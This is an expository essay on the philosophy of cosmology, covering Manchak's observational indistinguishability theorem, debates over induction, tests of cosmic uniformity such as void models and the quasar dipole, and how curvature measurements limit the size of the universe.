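*The Universe Is Unknowable From Within It* (Manchak 2025) adds that even the combined data of all possible observers would not settle the matter. That is true if the data are a collection of separate views. A record of exactly how all the views overlap would be enough to reconstruct M, but no one could hold that record, because only an observer at a God point could receive all of it.

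### What observation leaves open

In 2011 Manchak extended the theorem to particular features of the whole universe. Butterfield's *On Under-determination in Cosmology* lists four that M may have and its counterpart may lack. The first is global hyperbolicity, which means that the state of all space at one moment, together with the laws, can fix everything that happens before and after. The second is inextendibility, which means the spacetime is not part of a larger one. The third is the absence of certain kinds of holes, and the fourth is isotropy, which means no direction in space is special at any event. Removing one more point from a buffer copy in the chain is enough to produce a counterpart that lacks all four.

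In *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe*, Linford (2026) applies the method to whether the universe as a whole had a beginning. Linford argues that it had one only if every path into the past is finite and all observers can agree on which direction is the past. Any universe that meets these conditions and has no God point has a counterpart that does not meet them, and no observer could tell the two apart. Evidence that our own past leads back to a Big Bang therefore does not establish that everything began there.

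| What observers cannot establish | How a counterpart can differ |
|---|---|
| No region of space occurs twice | The same regions recur beyond every observer's view |
| Nobody can travel into their own past | A route from a later time to an earlier one opens outside a given observer's view |
| The state of space at one moment fixes the rest | A point is missing, and influences could come from the gap |
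| Spacetime is not a fragment of something larger | A point is missing that one could put back |
| No direction is special anywhere | Some directions lead towards a gap and others do not |
| The whole universe had a beginning | An added region has paths that run back for ever |

### What induction can add

Norton accepts Manchak's theorem but thinks it is mostly about deduction. It shows that observers cannot deduce the shape of their universe from what they see, but the same is true of nearly everything in science. No series of measurements can logically exclude a universe in which energy conservation holds until next Tuesday and then fails. Physicists reject that possibility by induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The theorem rules out one kind of induction, which extends local laws to the whole universe, because the two indistinguishable universes obey the same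 local laws. But they still differ in other ways, and another kind of induction might use that difference to choose between them.

Norton gives the example of Minkowski spacetime with half cut away, so that time stops everywhere at t = 0. An observer living before then could wait a millisecond, find that she still exists, and repeat the test as often as she liked. She might infer that another millisecond will always follow, which is true only in the full spacetime. By the same kind of reasoning, one might expect never to see a wormhole to a duplicate universe, because nobody has ever seen one. For the unrolled de Sitter universe, Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler hypotheses, favours a space without duplicates over one with 27.

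These inferences seem reasonable, but Norton cannot find what justifies them. He contrasts them with predictions about a radioactive atom. Quantum theory does not determine when the atom will decay, but it gives a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.999, that it will decay within ten half-lives. General relativity determines which ways a spacetime could continue beyond what an observer has seen, but it gives no probabilities for them.

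General principles do not fill the gap. The principle "what has always been so will always be so" must have exceptions. In a universe that will eventually collapse, observers have also survived every millisecond so far. They might see the collapse coming and know not to apply the principle, but Norton doubts that anyone could list the exceptions in advance without making the principle circular. Physicists sometimes defend the assumption that spacetime is as large as possible by asking why nature would stop building when it could carry on. That reasoning would also favour the 27 duplicates, which Occam's razor was supposed to remove.

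Norton thinks that facts about the world, rather than general rules, justify inductions. He can find no facts that would justify an induction here, but he still thinks it would be unreasonable to believe in the duplicates or the wormholes. He leaves the problem unsolved.

Bayes' theorem supports his diagnosis. In the truncated spacetime, if the millisecond test failed, the observer would not be there to record it. Whichever spacetime is real, every record that exists is therefore a record of success, so an unbroken record is no evidence for either. Whatever makes the full spacetime more credible must already be in the prior probabilities, and Norton points out that a Bayesian calculation is no more secure than the principles used to set those priors.

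Linford is more pessimistic about induction. On one popular account, going back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we may extend a pattern to new cases only if it involves the kind of property that appears in laws of nature. Nearly all known laws concern local properties, and the two universes in Manchak's theorem share all of those. Linford also replies to the objection that each counterpart is wildly improbable. There are a great many counterparts, so the chance that at least one is real could still be substantial. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims to know that the chance is negligible, but it does not show that the chance is large. If general relativity assigns no probabilities to whole universes, neither side can use it to calculate the chance.

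### Whether the chain is physically reasonable

Fano and Cinti (2021), in *Careful with Those Scissors, Eugene!*, object that Manchak's spacetimes are not physically reasonable, because no physical process produced some of their features. For example, nothing in the chain universe cuts the slits or joins their edges. Fano and Cinti argue that a spacetime can match a reasonable one in every small neighbourhood and still be unreasonable as a whole. They propose a further condition on reasonable spacetimes, which the chain fails.

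Manchak grants that the chain is artificial, but its purpose is to refute the general claim that all possible observations together would determine the structure of the universe, and one counterexample is enough for that. Butterfield adds that building a spacetime by cutting and pasting is no evidence that its features are rare among the solutions of Einstein's equation. Such a spacetime can be the easiest to describe of many that share those features.

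This only partly answers the objection, because an artificial example does not show whether any counterparts are worth taking seriously, which a cosmologist studying the actual universe will want to know. Linford tries to supply better counterparts. He starts with an expanding universe filled with dust and replaces one buffer in the chain with a time-reversed version of a standard model of a collapsing star, in which a cloud of dust bursts out into empty space. Some paths through the empty space extend back in time forever, so the universe as a whole has no beginning. The result satisfies Einstein's equation and the standard energy conditions everywhere. But it still relies on slits to connect the regions, so Fano and Cinti could repeat their complaint.

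The de Sitter pair is harder to dismiss. The circle and the line are both smooth and highly symmetrical, with no slits, holes or wormholes. No process inside either universe made its space closed or open, but the same is true of the overall shape of space in any standard cosmological model, so a rule that excluded every feature without a physical cause would exclude too much. Fano and Cinti's objection is strongest against the claim that almost every universe has a counterpart, which depends on the chain. It is much weaker against the claim that some quite ordinary universes have counterparts.

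### Conditions that would restore knowledge

With the right assumptions, observers might be able to work out the rest of the universe. Prediction is a good test of such assumptions, because in general relativity it can require knowledge of all of space at one moment. *Global Spacetime Structure* describes a small closed universe in which an observer can see all of space as it was at one moment. Even she cannot be certain of her predictions, because a point might be missing from spacetime in her future, and influences from the gap could make them wrong. Manchak showed that a prediction that holds in every inextendible universe compatible with an observer's past can concern only events on the very edge of that past.

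Lesourd (2021), in *Observations and predictions from past lightcones*, proves that, under certain conditions, one universe is observationally indistinguishable from a second only if they are the same universe. Both must be inextendible, and the equations must determine what develops from the state of space at a given moment. In the first universe, space must be finite, its state at one moment must determine the rest, and there must be no "null lines", which are endless light rays with no two points that a slower signal could connect. The second must have no holes and no routes into the past. The result holds because at least one event in the first universe has all of space at some moment in its past, and the equations determine everything else from the state of space at that moment.

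The theorem does not apply to Malament's example because de Sitter spacetime has null lines. It may not apply to our universe either. If the expansion keeps accelerating, nobody will ever see the whole of space as it was at any one moment, unless space is small enough to fit within the limits that the expansion sets. An observer also could not check that spacetime has no holes beyond her view.

In *Heraclitus-Maximal Worlds*, Manchak and Barrett try a different pair of conditions. The first is that no two events in a universe have exactly the same surroundings. They name it after Heraclitus, who said that nobody steps into the same river twice. The second, named after Leibniz, is that none of the universes under consideration is part of another. Under both conditions, two universes are observationally indistinguishable only if they are the same.

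The first condition requires that no two regions be alike, so each observer's past in the first universe can fit into the second in only one way. Together, these pasts form a complete copy of the first universe inside the second. By the Leibniz condition, the second cannot be larger, so the two are identical. The chain universe fails the first condition because it consists of endless copies. Our own universe may well satisfy that condition in its fine detail, although the smoothed-out models that cosmologists use do not.

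No observation could confirm either condition, because a universe that satisfies both can have the chain as a counterpart. The conditions also don't enable individual observers to tell which universe they are in. Manchak and Barrett describe four universes, each with the same four regions. Every observer is confined to one region, where she can see whether a particular point is missing.

| Universe | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 |
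|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | missing | missing | present | present |
| Second | present | present | missing | missing |
| Third | present | missing | missing | present |
| Fourth | missing | present | present | missing |

An observer in region 1 who finds her point missing could be in the first universe or the fourth. Whatever any observer sees, two universes remain possible. Observers in regions 1 and 2 could identify their universe by comparing their observations, but no signal passes between them.

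### The discussion of 2025

Manchak's 2025 essay presented the theorem to general readers and led to an exchange on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in the post *Philosopher JB Manchak discusses. Curious whether other philosophers of science concur?* (2025). A commenter named Tim argued that the result is ordinary scepticism stated in technical terms. Observation also cannot refute the possibility that the universe came into existence three seconds ago, complete with false memories. Empirical knowledge has never required evidence that logically excludes every alternative.

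Manchak replied that the theorem shows more than logical consistency, because it holds even if we assume that local laws apply everywhere. To choose between the universes, we have to assume something about the universe as a whole that the data do not justify, even with local induction. Both seem partly right. Tim is right that the theorem does not show that we know only what we can deduce. But the induction scientists use most confidently, that the same laws hold elsewhere, is not enough to tell these universes apart.

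Another commenter, Mike, suggested that we might make a stronger induction and infer that what is true of our past light cone as a whole is true of every observer's. If our past contains no route back in time, we could then conclude that there is none anywhere, since any such route would lie in the past of the events along it. Manchak agreed, but pointed out that other properties do not carry over. In the truncated Minkowski spacetime, each observer's past is free of holes, but the spacetime as a whole is not. Even if isotropy and global hyperbolicity did carry over, they would not be enough to tell us which universe we are in, because the de Sitter circle and its unrolled version have both.

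Cosmologists usually rely on an even stronger premise, the uniformity assumption. It would rule out the chain, whose slits make some places different from others. Butterfield judges that the assumption fits the observable universe well but is very hard to justify for the universe as a whole. It also would not rule out every counterpart. If matter evenly fills a cube with joined faces, every place in it is like every other, and the same is true of the endless stack of cubes.

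## Tests of whether our place in the universe is ordinary

On large scales, the universe looks much the same in every direction from Earth. This isotropy is cosmologists' main evidence for the uniformity assumption, but does not prove it. An observer at the centre of a huge spherical void, with matter growing steadily denser farther out, would also see the same sky in every direction. Observers away from the centre would see more galaxies on one side than on the other, but she could not check the view from their position.

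The assumption applies only to averages over large regions. *Theoretical Cosmology* puts the smallest scale on which the universe could count as uniform at roughly 330 to 560 million light years, though a stricter statistical measure would put it above three billion.

### From an equal view to a uniform universe

The usual argument for uniformity has three steps:

1. The universe looks the same in every direction from here.
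2. We are not specially placed, so it also looks the same in every direction from everywhere else.
3. Therefore it is the same everywhere.

On large scales, the universe looks the same in every direction from our location. The Copernican principle assumes that our location is not special, so the universe should look the same in every direction from other places too. It follows by geometry that conditions are the same everywhere. For any two places A and B, choose a third place C that is equally far from both. If the universe looks the same in every direction from C, conditions at A and B must match. Goodman (1995) points out in *Geocentrism re-examined* that isotropy around just two distinct points is enough to reach this conclusion.

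In 1968 Jürgen Ehlers, Pat Geren and Rainer Sachs proved a theorem that needs only the microwave background. If observers throughout an expanding region all see it as perfectly isotropic, the region must be uniform. Later work extended the result to radiation that is almost isotropic, as ours is. The theorem also requires the observers to move under gravity alone. *Does the Isotropy of the CMB Imply a Homogeneous Universe?* notes that the Copernican principle must supply this condition too for distant observers, and describes the principle as a purely philosophical assumption, though much weaker than assuming uniformity itself.

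Counting galaxies at different distances tests uniformity only indirectly, because astronomers see distant galaxies as they were long ago, so a change in numbers with distance could also be a change over time. According to *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, counts of radio sources taken at face value contradict a uniform universe. Astronomers usually assume uniformity and work out how the sources must have evolved to produce the counts. That is a reasonable way to study radio sources, but the counts cannot then be used as evidence for uniformity.

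Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023), in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, treat the Copernican principle as a working rule that cosmologists need to get started but that might be false. If we lived at the centre of an enormous void, we could learn about our surroundings from precise observations, but not about what kinds of matter and energy dominate the universe. The principle's usefulness is not evidence that it is true. They think its best justification is the success of the research that relies on it, and that cosmologists should keep looking for observations that conflict with it.

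### A giant void in place of dark energy

In the late 1990s, astronomers found that exploding stars called Type Ia supernovae were fainter than expected, given how much the expansion of the universe had stretched their light. These supernovae all reach nearly the same true brightness, so they had to be farther away than expected. In a uniform universe, this means the expansion is speeding up, and most cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy.

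A void could produce the same observations without dark energy. A void contains less matter to slow its expansion, so it expands faster than its surroundings. An astronomer at the centre who compares nearby supernovae with distant ones, whose light is older, finds a higher expansion rate nearby. She cannot easily tell whether the rate varies with location or has increased over time.

Clifton, Ferreira and Land (2008), in *Living in a Void*, fitted a void model to supernova data. At its centre, their best-fitting void was 71 percent less dense than its surroundings, and it extended about four billion light years. To see a microwave background as even as ours, we would have to be within about 50 million light years of the centre. If the void's radius is four billion light years, that central region makes up about one part in 500,000 of its volume.

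Whether this is the extraordinary coincidence it appears to be depends on where observers live. Clifton and colleagues mention an argument that observers might be most likely to find themselves at the centre of a large void. If so, we would be in a special place without being unusual observers. Koberinski and colleagues similarly note that a random point in space is probably in a void, whereas a random piece of matter is more likely to be in a galaxy. Whether our location in a galaxy counts as rare therefore depends on whether we sample space or matter.

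The supernova data available in 2008 were not enough to distinguish dark energy from a void. Clifton and colleagues would call a result decisive only if one model was about 150 times more probable than the other. A set of 115 supernovae favoured dark energy by about 15 to 1, while a larger set of 315 favoured the void by about 12 to 1. The team proposed looking at intermediate distances, where few supernovae had been observed. In a void whose density varies smoothly, the apparent acceleration fades away close to the centre, but with dark energy it does not. They estimated that about 700 well-placed supernovae would be enough to identify dark energy if it was real.

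That test works only if the void is smooth enough at its centre. *Rendering Dark Energy Void* (2009) constructs voids that match the dark-energy model's distances to better than one percent, and shows that removing the sharp spike at the centre need not spoil the match. Supernovae alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish a void from dark energy, because the way a void's density varies with distance can be chosen to fit the data.

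Adding other kinds of data made the void much harder to defend. Moss, Zibin and Scott (2010), in *Precision cosmology defeats void models for acceleration*, looked for voids that fit both the supernovae and the full pattern of the microwave background. They found some, but each made further predictions that were wrong:

- The local expansion rate would be about 45 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light years). The measured value they had to match was above 70.
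- The universe would be between 17.5 and 19 billion years old, which is too old to agree with observation.
- Matter near us would be only about half as clumpy as counts of nearby galaxy clusters indicate.

Wang and Dai (2013), in *Testing the local-void alternative to dark energy using galaxy pairs*, reached the same conclusion by testing the directions in which pairs of galaxies point. The pairs should have no preferred direction, but they will seem to have one if astronomers use the wrong model to convert their data into distances. Combined with data from supernovae and the microwave background, this test ruled out the popular void models at 4σ, a discrepancy that chance alone would produce less than once in 10,000 trials.

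Moss and colleagues had assumed that the Big Bang happened at the same time everywhere. Dropping that assumption allows a wider range of void models. In *The kSZ effect as a test of general radial inhomogeneity*, Bull, Clifton and Ferreira (2011) found a model in which the void's centre is about 800 million years older than regions far away. Its local expansion rate of 73.6 km/s/Mpc is in line with measurements, and it fits the supernovae and microwave background almost as well as the standard model does. Ruling it out required evidence of how the universe looks from somewhere other than Earth.

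### Distant gas as a mirror

Goodman proposed a way to test whether the universe also looks isotropic from far away. A half-silvered mirror billions of light years away, tilted at the right angle, would reflect part of the microwave background towards us from another direction. If the universe looks isotropic from both the mirror and Earth, the reflected radiation will have the same temperature as the radiation we see directly. If the temperatures differ, either the mirror is moving or the universe is not uniform.

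Free electrons in the hot gas of a galaxy cluster scatter a small fraction of the microwave background passing through it, some of it towards us. The scattered light reached the cluster from all directions, so it carries information about the cluster's whole sky. Because this light followed a bent path through the interior of our past light cone, some of it comes from parts of the early universe that we cannot see directly.

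In a void, an observer away from the centre would see the microwave background warmer on one side of her sky than on the other. Such a pattern, with one warm side and one cool side, is called a dipole. Its strength is

β = (z_in − z_out) / (2 + z_in + z_out),

where z_in is the redshift of the microwave background in the direction of the void's centre and z_out is its redshift in the opposite direction. The redshift is the fraction by which expansion has lengthened the light's waves. Suppose, for illustration, that z_in is 1,130 and z_out is 1,070. Then β is about 0.027, and the scattered light looks as it would if the cluster were moving through the microwave background at 2.7 percent of the speed of light, or about 8,000 kilometres per second. Clusters also have motions of their own, but these are typically about 400 kilometres per second and point in random directions. In a void, the shift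 would follow a pattern with distance from us.

When Goodman wrote, the measurements were crude. Observations of clusters limited any departure from uniformity to about 8 percent on the largest scales. Atoms in a remote gas cloud, which reveal the temperature around them, gave a similar limit. Light from the cloud has stretched to 2.776 times its original wavelength, so if the universe is uniform, the microwave background there should have been 2.776 times as hot as it is here today, or 7.58 degrees above absolute zero. The atoms indicated 7.4 degrees, give or take 0.8.

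Zhang and Stebbins (2010), in *Confirmation of the Copernican principle at Gpc radial scale and above*, made the test much stronger by using all the free electrons in space instead of only those in clusters. Electrons are spread unevenly, so if the matter around us were streaming outward relative to the microwave background, electrons scattering the background light would leave a fine pattern of warm and cool spots on the sky. A void large enough to replace dark energy would need outward speeds of at least 10,000 kilometres per second. They roughly estimated that the pattern would then have a strength of at least 80 square microkelvins. Telescopes at the South Pole and in Chile had already shown that it was below 6.5 and 8 respectively. In a more detailed calculation for one simple kind of void, the versions that fitted the supernova data gave values above 1,000.

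The same data limit smaller departures from uniformity. Zhang and Stebbins divided the space around us into shells about five billion light years thick and found that the expansion rate in each shell could differ from the overall rate by no more than about one percent.

Scattering also ruled out void models with an uneven Big Bang. Bull and colleagues could keep the scattered signal from nine clusters within the observed limits by adjusting the timing of the Big Bang. But under the best such model they found, the supernova data were billions of times less probable than under the standard model. The combined pattern from all the free electrons was even harder to match, because contributions from every distance add up.

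These results depend on further assumptions. Zhang and Stebbins assumed that ordinary matter, dark matter and radiation started with the same void-shaped variation, and that space outside the void is uniform. Bull and colleagues assumed that we are exactly at the centre, that the density varies smoothly, and that the early universe had the same ratio of light to matter everywhere. Someone who wanted to keep the void could drop one of these assumptions, but that would mean adding new freedom to the model each time it failed, and the model was supposed to be attractive because it did without dark energy.

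*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, written before most of this work, describes the Copernican premise as plausible but untestable. That now seems too pessimistic for the region we can observe. Scattered light gives some information about whether the sky is isotropic as seen from distant galaxies, which we can't visit, and it would have revealed a giant void. *Theoretical Cosmology*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, accepts that scattering and the growth of cosmic structure support approximate uniformity within our past light cone.

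### Counting sources ahead and behind

Seen from Earth, the microwave background is slightly warmer in one direction and cooler in the opposite one. The usual explanation for this dipole is that the Sun is moving through the background at about 370 kilometres per second. If this is right, and matter is uniform on large scales, the same motion should affect counts of distant galaxies. George Ellis and John Baldwin proposed this test in 1984.

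Motion raises the count ahead of us in two ways. It shifts the apparent positions of sources towards the direction of travel, as rain seems to slant towards a moving car. It also makes the sources ahead look brighter, so that more of them are bright enough for a survey to detect. For a speed v, the fractional excess over the average in the forward direction is

D = [2 + x(1 + α)] v/c.

Here x measures how quickly the number of sources rises as the survey reaches fainter ones, and α measures how quickly a source's brightness falls at higher frequencies. If x is 1.5 and α is 1, for example, D is five times v/c, or about 0.6 percent. Detecting such a small excess requires hundreds of thousands of sources.

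In 2021 Nathan Secrest and colleagues applied the test to quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies, using a catalogue from an infrared space telescope. *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* (2026) reports that the dipole pointed within about 27 degrees of the one in the microwave background but was more than twice as strong as expected. A discrepancy this large (4.9σ) would arise by chance about once in a million trials. Earlier counts of radio galaxies had also given large dipoles, but with less statistical significance (*Large-scale peculiar velocities in the universe*, 2025).

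Nearby galaxies are clumped, and a clump in the forward direction could explain the anomaly by adding to the dipole. *Clustering properties of the CatWISE2020 quasar catalogue* (2025) considers this much less plausible for the quasars, because 99 percent of the 1.4 million in the catalogue lie beyond a redshift of 0.1 (about 1.4 billion light years). It also cites a 4.8σ confirmation from radio surveys alone. Ground-based radio telescopes and an infrared satellite share almost no sources of error, so an instrumental explanation would require a fault in both. The paper concludes that the statistical significance of the anomaly is "no longer in question".

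Dust and stars in the Milky Way force astronomers to leave out part of the sky, and on a partial sky a more complicated pattern can look like a dipole. *The CatWISE2020 Quasar dipole* (2025) reassesses the quasar result with a fuller treatment of this problem and of clustering. *The kinematic cosmic dipole beyond Ellis and Baldwin* (2026) drops the formula's assumption that each source's brightness changes with frequency in a simple way. It still finds the anomaly, which it reports now exceeds 5σ in several independent surveys. *Overdispersed radio source counts and excess radio dipole detection* (2025) reports another excess among radio sources, while a paper it cites by Jeremy Darling finds galaxy counts consistent with the microwave background.

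If the excess is real, the quasars themselves might be moving. The dipole depends on our speed relative to the sources, so doubling it would require the quasars to share a motion about as fast as the Sun's and in the opposite direction. In standard cosmology, such motions should average out over regions that large. *Measuring cosmic bulk flow with kinetic Sunyaev-Zel'dovich velocity reconstruction* (2026) uses scattered microwave light to set upper limits on shared motions, a check that does not depend on counting sources. *Testing the cosmological principle with quasars* proposes another check, which is to look for a dipole in the quasars' redshifts instead of their numbers, so that uneven clustering matters less.

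The void models challenged the premise that we are not specially placed, whereas the dipole mismatch casts doubt on the observation that the universe is isotropic around us. If all the quasars in view were drifting through the microwave background, observers in other galaxies would presumably find the same drift, so our position could be ordinary. The uniformity assumption would still be wrong on that scale, because one direction would be special. Radio and infrared surveys agree on the mismatch, which makes it hard to dismiss, but without an accepted explanation it is too early to say that the uniformity assumption has failed.

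### A smaller void around us

Some cosmologists think that we live in a smaller void, about a billion light years in radius, inside a universe that does contain dark energy. They propose this mainly because the present expansion rate comes out higher when astronomers measure it from nearby objects than when they infer it from the microwave background. Matter flowing out of a void would raise the nearby value.

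The scattering test of Zhang and Stebbins does not exclude a void of this size. It rules out only deep voids with a radius of more than about 2.8 billion light years, and shallow ones can be larger. But Koberinski and colleagues note that voids as large as two billion light years across are well above the scale at which the universe is usually estimated to become uniform. Standard theory would therefore have trouble explaining how such a void formed, and we would also have to be fairly near its centre.

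Such a void would not easily account for the quasar dipole either. Nearly all the quasars are beyond its edge, so it could not reduce their numbers on one side of the sky. It could set us in motion, but that motion would increase the microwave background dipole as well as the quasar dipole.

### Too few samples on one sky

Cosmologists need to know how much features of the sky normally vary before they can call one abnormal. Their theories predict how strong the hot and cold spots of each size in the microwave background should be on average, but not where each spot will be. Cosmologists test these predictions by comparing our sky with the range of skies the theories allow. This works well for small spots, because the sky has room for many of them, but less well for very large ones, because it has room for only a few.

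Cosmologists sort the pattern by a whole number ℓ, with features about 180/ℓ degrees across. Each value of ℓ provides 2ℓ + 1 independent measurements, so even a perfect instrument leaves a fractional uncertainty in the strength of

√(2/(2ℓ + 1)).

| ℓ | Approximate size of features | Independent measurements | Unavoidable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 degrees | 5 | 63 percent |
| 10 | 18 degrees | 21 | 31 percent |
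| 1,000 | 0.18 degrees | 2,001 | 3 percent |

This limit is called cosmic variance. We can observe only a few of the universe's largest features, so estimating how much they vary is like estimating how much people vary in height from a sample of five. More precise measurements won't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the small sample and we have no way to enlarge it.

This difficulty has led to a lasting dispute over why the largest features of the microwave background are weaker than the standard model predicts. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* describes one group of cosmologists who regard the weakness as a statistical accident and another who think it needs an explanation, such as a universe small enough for light to have travelled all the way round. There are too few measurements to tell from the data alone which group is right, but the second group can test its explanation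 by looking for other effects it predicts, such as repeated patterns on the sky.

Light scattered by distant galaxy clusters might supply a few more samples, since each cluster receives radiation from a different part of the early universe. The shortage of samples matters less for the quasar dipole, because we can predict its main part from our own speed rather than from an average over many possible skies. Only the part due to clustering varies at random, and under the standard model it should be small at the distances of quasars.

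### How far the evidence reaches

All these tests concern matter and radiation in our past. Even light scattered by a distant cluster cannot show us anything beyond our particle horizon. The quasars and supernovae are much nearer than that horizon.

The tests also cover a limited period. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* points out that the argument from the microwave background applies only from the time the universe became transparent until now. A universe can be nearly isotropic during such a period but strongly lopsided long before and after it.

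A void or density gradient that extended far beyond the horizon could go undetected by every test described here. If the density changed by one percent over a distance a thousand times greater than we can see, it would change by only about one part in 100,000 within our view, and the region we observe would look uniform. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* compares us to an ant that sits on top of a sand dune in the Sahara and concludes that the world is made of sand dunes.

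## What measurements inside the horizon say about space outside it

A surveyor who finds that the ground falls away by eight inches over a mile can work out the size of the Earth, assuming the Earth is round. Similarly, cosmologists measure how space curves within the region they can see and calculate how large the whole universe would be if it curved by the same amount everywhere.

Two other kinds of evidence could help us infer what space is like beyond the horizon. A very long wave in the density of matter, with its peaks and troughs far out of view, would make one side of the visible region slightly denser than the other. If space closes on itself, light from a single place may reach us from more than one direction.

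### Curvature and total size

In flat space, the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. In positively curved space they add up to more, as they do on the surface of a globe, and in negatively curved space they add up to less. Cosmologists describe the curvature with a number, Ω_K, whose sign is, confusingly, the opposite of the curvature's. The curvature radius, which is the distance over which departures from flat geometry become large, is

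R_c = c / (H₀ √|Ω_K|),

where H₀ is the Hubble parameter today. If space has the simplest shape that its curvature allows, the sign of Ω_K determines whether it is finite:

- If Ω_K is negative, space is closed. It is the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a sphere, with no edge and a total volume of 2π²R_c³.
- If Ω_K is zero, space is flat and infinite.
- If Ω_K is positive, space is open and also infinite.

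Astronomers measure Ω_K with a natural ruler. Sound waves in the early universe gave matter a preferred spacing, which expansion has since stretched to about 480 million light years. This spacing appears in both the spots of the microwave background and the distribution of galaxies. At a given distance, the ruler covers a larger angle on the sky in closed space than in flat space, and a smaller one in open space.

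The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey based in Arizona, measures this ruler in galaxies and in the hydrogen gas that lies in front of distant quasars. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined its data with the microwave background and found

1000 Ω_K = 2.1 ± 1.1,

with H₀ at 68.51 kilometres per second per megaparsec. The Hubble radius, c/H₀, is then 14.3 billion light years, and R_c is 14.3/√0.0021, or about 310 billion light years. That is nearly seven times the distance to the farthest matter we can see. Even at that distance, such slight curvature would make the ruler look only about 0.4 percent smaller than it would in flat space.

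Taken at face value, the result favours an open universe. But chance alone would produce a departure from flatness this large about one time in twenty, and Adame and colleagues regard the data as consistent with flat space. The calculation also assumes that dark energy is a cosmological constant. Dark energy that changes over time can partly imitate curvature, and the same data favour changing dark energy over the standard model more strongly (2.7σ) than they favour curvature (2.0σ). The apparent curvature may therefore come from some other error in the model.

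Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, avoided that assumption by comparing supernova distances with measured expansion rates, without using the microwave background. With three supernova samples and the DESI data, they found values of Ω_K between 0.22 and 0.33, each about two standard errors from zero. These values have the same sign as the DESI value but are at least 100 times larger, and they imply a curvature radius of only 25 to 31 billion light years. When they kept only the supernovae in the range of distances that the DESI data cover, one of the three values became negative. Data from the Planck satellite alone had earlier hinted at a closed universe. Because there are hints in both directions, it is too early to say whether Ω_K is positive, negative or zero.

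### How small the universe could be

Even without a firm sign, the measurements can limit how small a closed universe could be. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011) calculated such a limit in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size of the Universe*. They combined flat, open and closed space with three rules for dark energy to get nine models, and gave each a prior probability of 1/9. They updated these probabilities with data from the microwave background, galaxies and supernovae. They then averaged what the models implied about the size of the universe, weighting each model by its updated probability and counting flat and open universes as infinite.

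The result was a 99 percent probability that the whole universe has at least 251 times the volume of the region from which any signal can have reached us. The result is given as 251 "Hubble spheres", but that name is misleading because the unit is the volume inside the particle horizon, which is more than 30 times larger than the Hubble sphere.

The figure depends heavily on how the prior probability of a curved model is spread over the possible values of Ω_K. Vardanyan and colleagues tried two priors. The first spread the probability evenly over absolute values of Ω_K from 0 to 1. The data excluded all but one or two percent of that range, which made a closed universe with a cosmological constant about 100 times less probable than a flat one. The second spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from 0.00001 to 1. The data excluded only about two of those five orders of magnitude,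 so the odds against the closed universe were about two to one. The bound was 398 with the first prior and 251 with the second.

Without averaging, the most flexible closed model gave a bound of only about 30. Much of the increase to 251 therefore comes from the probability that the calculation assigns to infinite universes. Using that probability is legitimate if one accepts the priors, but it is not a measurement of distant space.

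The priors matter even more when the question is whether the universe is infinite. In *How flat can you get?*, Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2009) gave flat, open and closed universes equal prior probabilities, so the probability of an infinite universe started at two thirds. With the first prior, the data raised it to 98 percent. With the second, it stayed between 67 and 69 percent in most of their calculations.

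The DESI result allows a rough update. For a closed universe much larger than the region in view, the number of horizon volumes is

N ≈ (3π/2)(R_c/r)³,

where r is the distance to the particle horizon, about 46 billion light years. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 1 percent chance that Ω_K is below −0.00046. A universe with exactly that value would contain about 14,000 horizon volumes. But this bound is so high partly because the measured value happens to be positive. If the same errors were centred on zero, the bound would be about 1,000. That is still well above the earlier figure of 30, and it comes from better measurements rather than from averaging. Allowing dark energy to change would lower it.

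More data will not improve the bound indefinitely. Matter is slightly uneven even on the largest scales we can see, which gives our region a small curvature equivalent to an Ω_K of about 0.00001. Vardanyan and colleagues argued in 2009 that astronomers could reliably tell a curved universe from a flat one only if the size of Ω_K were at least about 0.0001. A closed universe at that threshold would have a curvature radius of 1.4 trillion light years and contain about 140,000 horizon volumes. If the universe is closed but larger than that, measurements of curvature will never distinguish it from an infinite one.

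### Waves longer than the visible universe

The density of matter varies in waves of many lengths, and some of these waves may be longer than the region we can see. An observer who sees only a short piece of such a wave could in principle notice its average height, slope and slight bend.

She can learn little from the average height. Mihaylov, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* that the average over the whole visible region is almost impossible to distinguish from the background density and curvature. She can detect the wave only from differences within the region.

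The slope is the change in density from one side of the visible region to the other. If the wave is ten times as long as the region is wide, this change is at most about 30 percent of the difference in density between the wave's peak and trough. If the wave is 100 times as long, the change is at most about 3 percent. The bend shrinks faster, becoming 100 times smaller when the wave becomes ten times longer.

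The slope is harder to see in the microwave background than these figures suggest. For ordinary density waves, gravity pulls everything in view down the slope together, which cancels most of the effect. Most of the remaining effect comes from the bend, which changes the largest hot and cold features, where cosmic variance is greatest.

Ellis and Uzan estimate the longest wave that could have a detectable effect and get three very different answers depending on what they count as detectable.

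| What sets the limit | Longest wave, in Hubble radii | In billions of light years |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the wave affects the predicted pattern at all | about 200 | about 2,900 |
| Whether a perfect instrument could notice it on our one sky | 10 to 20 | 140 to 290 |
| Whether actual observations could reveal it | 1.15 | 16 |

The first limit is theoretical. A cosmologist calculating the average pattern in the microwave background can leave out waves longer than this limit without changing the answer. The second limit accounts for cosmic variance, which would hide the effect of any wave longer than that limit. The third also accounts for instrumental errors and the part of the sky hidden by the Milky Way, and it depends on the model. Ellis and Uzan take it from a study of finite spaces, which have a longest possible wave, and ask how large such a space can be before the data can no longer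 distinguish it from an infinite one.

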